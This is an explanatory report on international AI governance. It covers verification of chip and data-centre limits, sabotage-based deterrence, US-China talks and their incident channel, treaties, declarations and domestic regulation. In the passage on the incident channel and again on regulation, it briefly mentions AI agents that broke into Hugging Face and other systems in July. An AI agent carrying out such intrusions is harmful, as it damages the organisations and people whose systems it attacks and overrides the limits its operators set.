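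In mid-November Congress was considering whether to include the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill. The March version of the act would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a check on exported chips, such as a location signal or an inspection. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections, so an owner who knew the date could move chips in or out beforehand. A year is realistic for simple measures, and Avellar lists several that a government could introduce in about that time in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

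### Monitoring data centres

Without replacing a data centre's chips, inspectors could attach a network tap to record the data that the chips send one another. The amount of traffic could help inspectors tell whether the chips are training a large model, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, or answering customers' questions, which requires much less traffic between servers. Inspectors could also rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results with the recording.

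The second device measures physical signs such as electricity use. If a site draws 100 megawatts but its declared work accounts for only 70, the operator has to explain the other 30. An operator could cheat by declaring a wasteful version of a job, running an efficient version, and using the spare capacity for something else. Baker and colleagues therefore want better estimates of how efficiently each job could run.

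Neither device is ready for use between rivals. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) offers only a schematic design for a network tap and doesn't deal with hidden data centres. MIRI's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a system that engineers could add quickly to existing sites. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that states could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. So far they haven't made that effort, and researchers have done most of the work.

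### Checks built into chips

A chip could keep a protected record of its own work for inspectors to analyse. Baker and colleagues think this could eventually have a smaller margin of error than any other method. Some of the necessary security features are already common because customers want protection against hackers.

A treaty would be hard to check and enforce because it needs chips that resist tampering by their owners and that rival states trust. Chinese inspectors would have to trust records from Nvidia-designed chips, and American inspectors those from Huawei's. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that on-chip metering, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and enforcement through hardware do not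 yet exist at the standard governments would need. Older chips without secure features might also need replacing.

### Spies, interviews and whistleblowers

States could use human sources now. If 300 people know about a secret project and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 95%. By choosing loyal people, the government could cut each person's chance to 0.1% and the chance of any report to 26%. Interviews have a similar weakness, since they depend on how well people lie.

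Intelligence agencies can work without the other side's permission, using satellites, intercepted messages and hacking. But they may be wrong, as American agencies were about Iraq's weapons in 2003, and they often can't show their evidence to others without exposing a source.

Rivals would probably want to do the checking themselves. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* counts 61 verification arrangements in past agreements between two parties, and in 58 of them the parties inspected each other. If the United States and China did the same, secrets would be harder to protect, because every inspector would work for the rival.

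### How good do the checks have to be?

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers: chip features, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each independently caught 30% of violations, together they would catch 88%. The figure would be lower if one trick, such as building a data centre underground, defeated several layers at once. More layers also mean more false alarms. If each layer had a 5% chance of raising one in any year, a compliant state would be falsely accused about once every four years.

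Katzke and Futerman argue that checks don't have to be perfect, because a state that prefers mutual restraint needs only enough confidence in its rival. In the RAND game, with a shared cost of racing of 25, a country should hold back if it sees more than a 64% chance that its rival will too. Suppose it starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the rival is cheating, and then inspections that catch 60% of cheats find nothing. The chance that the rival is honest rises to 71%, above the 64% needed. But with a shared cost of only 10, the country would race even if it were certain that its rival was honest, so better inspections would make no difference.

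### How the window could close

Most of these methods assume that building a dangerous model takes a lot of chips. Barnett's *The Closing Window* examines what could undermine this and other conditions for control. Its plan for restraint would ban training runs above a set size, move all large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would make the limit easier to evade. People could keep using existing models.

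Better algorithms are the main threat to this plan, because they keep cutting the number of chips a given model needs ("Does leaving most states out make restraint easier or harder?"). Within a few years, developers might be able to train a dangerous model on a group of chips too small to be monitored. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but inspectors would then have to watch universities and small companies, and eventually homes.

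Developers might also learn to split one large training run among many small sites. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored machines or ask internet providers to look for traffic between them, but Barnett thinks a competent cheater might disguise that traffic.

Restricting research would slow both developments, and Barnett thinks some restriction would be necessary for any pause longer than a few months. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier. Interviews would work much less well once AI did the research, and companies already use AI for a growing share of their research ("Does an early lead in AI last?").

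A limit on training also does little about a dangerous model that already exists. Such a model might take tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run. Deleting it would not solve the problem, because training produces many copies and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them are gone.

Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Five are almost impossible to reverse, including progress in algorithms and the creation or release of a dangerous model. Four are reversible, such as a government's refusal to allow inspections. Barnett gives no date for a point of no return and argues that governments should act early because they may recognise it only after passing it. That reasoning could justify almost any precaution, so the case for acting early depends on the steps requiring little sacrifice.

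Some of the measures Barnett proposes, such as tracking chips, funding research on monitoring and exchanging information about data centres, would hardly slow anyone down. But Barnett also wants to keep chipmaking in a few places, which would keep China dependent on factories whose supply Washington can cut off. Beijing is spending heavily to escape that dependence, partly because of American export controls. The controls may therefore be adding to the number of factories that inspectors would have to watch.

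### Deterrence by sabotage

A treaty can include penalties that need no new decision to take effect. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. A similar procedure might help enforce AI limits on a medium-sized country, but sanctions would be a weaker threat to the United States or China.

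Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to enforce limits in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state seemed close to dominating others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking it and, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. Every state would expect this, so none would try to dominate the others. They call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the major powers are already close to it.

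The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on detection, because radar can detect a missile launch but no instrument can measure how close a company is to superintelligence. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expects outsiders to find AI progress hard to track precisely. A new algorithm could bring a rival much closer to superintelligence without any change visible to satellites. A state that misjudged a rival's progress might attack a harmless project or wait until it was too late.

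Deciding what should trigger an attack is also hard. A precise red line, such as a maximum size for training runs, would become outdated as algorithms improved, while a vague one, such as "no bid for dominance", would leave each side unsure what counted as crossing it. Mueller notes that a clear red line also lets a rival go right up to it safely, and that leaders dislike committing to retaliation in advance.

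The attacks least likely to start a war are also the least likely to work. Hacking a data centre's cooling system might delay one training run, and the victim might never learn who did it. Stopping a national programme would take far more, since destroying Huawei's data centre at Horinger would remove only about 4% of the computing power that China had at the end of 2025. Bombing enough sites to make a real difference would be an act of war against a nuclear power. It could also make the target more determined, as when Iraq began a larger and more secret nuclear programme after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981.

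Deterrence by sabotage also requires both sides to leave their data centres open to attack. Mueller points out that a state can't both fully protect its AI industry and leave it vulnerable to reassure a rival. American companies have many sites and strong commercial reasons to protect them. China might prefer not to attack, since it could let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use.

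The threat of sabotage may make a government hesitate before announcing a crash programme to build superintelligence. But it is a poor way to enforce a detailed limit, because leaders would have to risk war over uncertain evidence.

### What one state could do alone

A state that expected to lead in AI could try to remove its rival's reason to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince others that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Its proposals limit how the United States would use a lead but don't require it to slow down.

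Rivals discount promises of restraint because they are easy to make. If a government could gain 100 by dominating a rival and would lose 20 in reputation by breaking its word, it would promise restraint whatever it intended. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much, because an aggressive government gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and would spend the same amount. A signal is convincing only if the government would lose more by breaking its commitment than it would gain from domination. Even then, a rival that believes the current president might worry about the next one.

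Patell and Guest suggest several steps the United States could take soon. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including a covert one, though this would make it harder for presidents to act quickly and secretly. Developers could train models to respect other countries' sovereignty, though users can often get around such training and a rival would find it hard to check. Some steps could backfire. For example, a public rule on AI-designed weapons might convince Beijing that such weapons were nearly ready.

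Stronger signals would have far greater drawbacks. The United States could put many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them over the internet. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone, but American companies would depend on a foreign government. Alternatively, the United States could build weapons that worked only after an enemy had struck first, but this would require sensors that neither side could fool. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

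Weaker signals could still sway an undecided rival. Suppose Beijing would attack only if it saw more than a 30% chance of American domination. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States will gain the power to dominate and a 70% chance that it would then use that power, so the overall chance is 35%. If American actions lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance that the power would be used to 55%, the overall chance would fall to about 28% and Beijing would wait.

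Mueller suggests that the leading country take an easier step and stop exaggerating what AGI would do for its armed forces. The US government could do this immediately, though Trump has done the opposite by declaring that whoever wins AI wins. The government would also have to compete with AI companies, which attract investors by making similar claims.

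## What have governments agreed so far?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. American officials say the two countries' presidents have also agreed that people should take part in any military decision that uses AI. Other governments have signed declarations on safe AI and a treaty on AI and human rights. No international agreement yet limits how capable a model may be or how much compute a developer may use to train it.

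### Talking, notifying, promising and limiting

The least demanding agreements only commit governments to talk. A notification agreement goes further by requiring them to report certain events. In 1971, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon.

When a state makes a promise about its own conduct, other states have no way to check it. In January 2022 Russia joined four other nuclear powers in declaring that a nuclear war must never be fought. The next month it invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. If states agree to a limit instead, they can see when one of them exceeds it. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, and each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

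### US–China talks before 2026

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, and not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was new for China, but neither country gave up much, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. Both remained free to use AI to detect incoming missiles, find the other side's submarines and run conventional weapons.

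### The September 2026 agreement

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists whom Stanford's DigiChina project consulted after the visit were unsure how promising the new channels were.

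On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists AI among the subjects, alongside trade and critical minerals. These were presumably the talks that China's state radio describes as the first exchange on AI under the two countries' trade-consultation mechanism. Officials who negotiate tariffs can trade a concession on AI for one on magnets or soybeans, but they are less likely than engineers or generals to recognise a dangerous model.

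Xi then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

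Each government published its own account of the agreement. The table compares the White House's fact sheet, as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), with the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
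| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Purpose of the channel | SI incidents | AI incidents |
| Agreement to use the term "super intelligence" | Yes, by both leaders | Not mentioned |

When a reporter asked about the difference in terms, China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American term but did not adopt it. The difference is harmless as long as both sides mean AI in general, as the Trump administration does. It could cause trouble in a treaty, because a ban on "super intelligence" might cover every chatbot in one language and no existing system in the other.

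### How the incident channel might work

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The 1963 nuclear hotline was actually a teleprinter, which gave each side time to translate and think. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents is the closer precedent because it specified what governments had to report. Washington and Beijing have not published a definition of an AI incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that neither has said who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

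A working channel could still be valuable. If agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an American cyberattack, and a quick message from Washington could stop it from retaliating. But a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message, so Beijing would want evidence, such as the agents' logs, which might reveal how their American developer tests its models. To make the channel work, governments would therefore have to share the information that they and their companies most want to keep from a rival.

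Calls between governments also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary.

### The Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plans contained no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

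Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Public accounts describe what the two leaders agreed but don't name any officials who held a separate session on AI, so it is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November, as both governments had said it would, or whether the leaders' conversation replaced it.

On 20 November, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to set safety rules for AI together, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik, but he named no rule in the remarks it quoted. The same day, Bessent said in a television interview that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal,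 2026) gives a fuller version, in which Bessent added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

The understanding goes further than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is also a change of direction, since neither the United States nor China endorsed a non-binding declaration at a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 endorsed it.

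The effect of the understanding between Trump and Xi depends on what "involved" and "major" mean. The American strikes on Iran hit about one target every three minutes. An officer who approved each target from a list at that pace would be involved, even with no time to check any of them. A drone that picks out and destroys a single lorry might not count as a major action. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

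### Declarations, the UN and the Manchester Compact

The widest early agreement was the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU recognised that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The United States, China, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among those that signed. Britain, the host, had not invited Russia. The signatories promised to cooperate on understanding the risks but did not agree to any limits. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a milder statement, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

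Governments have repeatedly left military uses out of international texts on AI. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions without a vote, an American one on safe AI and a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use it. Both cover only non-military AI. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature the same year, will legally require countries that ratify it to protect human rights when they use AI. It excludes national defence and lets governments exempt national security activities. Russia had already lost its seat in the Council after invading Ukraine.

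Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026 with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and Russia had no visible part in the call. With only six governments signing, it could represent very few less developed states.

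Poorer states have more influence at the UN, where each has a vote. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue open to every member. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 experts by 117 votes to two, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel reviews evidence and the dialogue is a forum for discussion, so neither can require governments or companies to do anything.

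Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to go further and develop a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. No state has to respond, and Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue most of the plan.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact". According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain plans to pursue it as president of the G20 in 2027. The G20 is better placed than the Paris Call to reach the states that matter most, since its members include the United States,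 China and Russia. India, Brazil and the African Union are also members, though the poorest countries are represented only through the African Union. But the G20 decides by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI.

### Autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. The treaty's members later gave their expert group until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The talks work by consensus, so Russia was able to block the agenda of a meeting in March 2022, and the delegates had to talk informally.

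Russia argues that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. This position protects weapons it is using in Ukraine, such as the V2U drone. China has said it favours a ban, but in 2018 it defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that a drone a person could switch off after launch would not count. The United States long preferred voluntary rules.

Many less developed states want a treaty on autonomous weapons. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries called for urgent negotiations, and West African states did the same in Freetown the following year. These states are more likely to face such weapons than to build the best ones, so they would give up little under a ban. But less developed states don't all agree. India voted with Russia against a General Assembly resolution on the subject in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to four, with China abstaining. By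 November 2025, the United States was also voting against a similar resolution.

### What each agreement leaves alone

| Agreement or proposal | Kind | Interest it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Promising | AI in conventional weapons, missile warning and submarine hunting |
| US–China dialogue, 2026 | Talking | Building, selling and exporting AI |
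| US–China incident channel, 2026 | Notifying | Secrecy, because each side decides what to report |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, 2026 | Promising | AI that finds targets, and weapons for smaller attacks |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Promising | The pace of development |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Promising, in legally binding form | Defence and national security |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Promising and notifying | Companies' freedom to release new models |
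| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | Talking | All commercial and military uses |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | Talking, with some promises | All existing weapons |
| Guterres's framework and the Manchester Compact | Proposals | Unknown until governments negotiate a text |

None of the entries in the table sets a limit on AI. The main international limits on AI now in force are export controls, which the United States imposes on China without its agreement. These controls make it harder for China to believe that the dialogue is sincere. Sputnik reported that Xi told Trump in talks on 24 September that the two countries should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other. Two months later, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies.

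The United States has also ruled out turning the talks into a stronger arrangement. After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### How competition weakens rules at home

Governments that won't accept limits from abroad can still regulate their own companies, but rivalry discourages that too. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes safer by removing AI safeguards that might slow it down. Each government fears that its rival will gain from any rule it adopts, so they all loosen their rules and end up more exposed.

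Abiri argues that weakening AI regulation to gain a lead defeats its own purpose. The lead won't last because AI spreads quickly, and the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Clear rules can also help companies by reducing uncertainty about who will be liable for harm. Weak oversight makes a country less secure because it gives enemies better tools for disinformation and biological weapons and makes uncontrollable AI more likely.

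The argument about security is the most convincing, because the July break-ins showed that a country's own models can cause the harm. The argument about leads has weakened since 2025, now that the American lead has widened again and AI does more of the research. Abiri's claim that regulation attracts investment is hard to reconcile with the fact that most investment has gone to the United States.

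Trump's record fits Abiri's description. He revoked Biden's order on safety tests, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws on the grounds that the country was in a race with its adversaries. In September 2026 he cited the lead over China again when he rejected the slowdown that AI company leaders wanted. His refusal mattered because the companies would probably need the government's approval to slow down together, since an agreement between competitors to hold back products could break American antitrust law.

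That same month, according to The Straits Times, Trump agreed with Xi to the alert system for accidents but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Guardrails might prevent accidents, but they might also slow development.

How much a rule slows a country down depends on the rule's design. Suppose the United States leads by seven months and requires a month of testing before each release. If companies keep working on the next model during the tests, the lead falls to six months and stays there. A rule that slowed research itself by 10% would shrink the lead by about 1.2 months every year and eliminate it in about six years. Most proposed safety rules involve tests and reports, so they are closer to the one-month delay. A one-month delay would matter more if AI research were speeding up sharply.

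### The case for loose rules

Supporters of Trump's position point out that American rules bind American companies first. They argue that if China kept developing AI at full speed, the world would still face most of the danger, and the more careful country would have less influence over how AI developed. They also object that 50 states could write 50 different laws, which Google could afford to follow more easily than a start-up could.

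Early rules can also cover the wrong models. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, with about a thirtieth as many. A law with the same threshold would have burdened the largest American developers while exempting a model that alarmed Washington.

These are good reasons to write careful rules and to prefer one national law, but weaker reasons to have no rules, because some rules protect a country whatever its rivals do. For example, a test that helps stop an American model from breaking into American hospital computers is useful even if China does no such testing.

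Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If every government took that view and the United States kept blocking the principles, none would legislate.

### States that regulated anyway

China is the most important example of a state that regulates AI while racing to develop it. Since August 2023 it has required many companies to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public, and since September 2025 it has required labels on AI-generated content. Chinese models kept improving under these rules. But the rules serve the Communist Party's interest in controlling information, and the government softened them to help the industry. An April 2023 draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate.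 The final version called for steps to improve the data instead, and exempted research.

South Korea wants to be one of the world's top three AI powers, but its AI law still took effect in January 2026. The government put off fines for at least a year. The EU has applied rules to general-purpose models since August 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying separate rules on high-risk uses by up to 16 months, partly to help European companies compete.

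California may be the best example of a government regulating AI despite the rivalry, because several leading developers have their headquarters there and would be harmed by any mistake in the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024, then signed a lighter one in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The federal government also intervened in 2026, temporarily restricting exports of Anthropic's Fable. In each case, the rivalry affected how strict the rules were or how soon they applied, but did not stop the government from acting.
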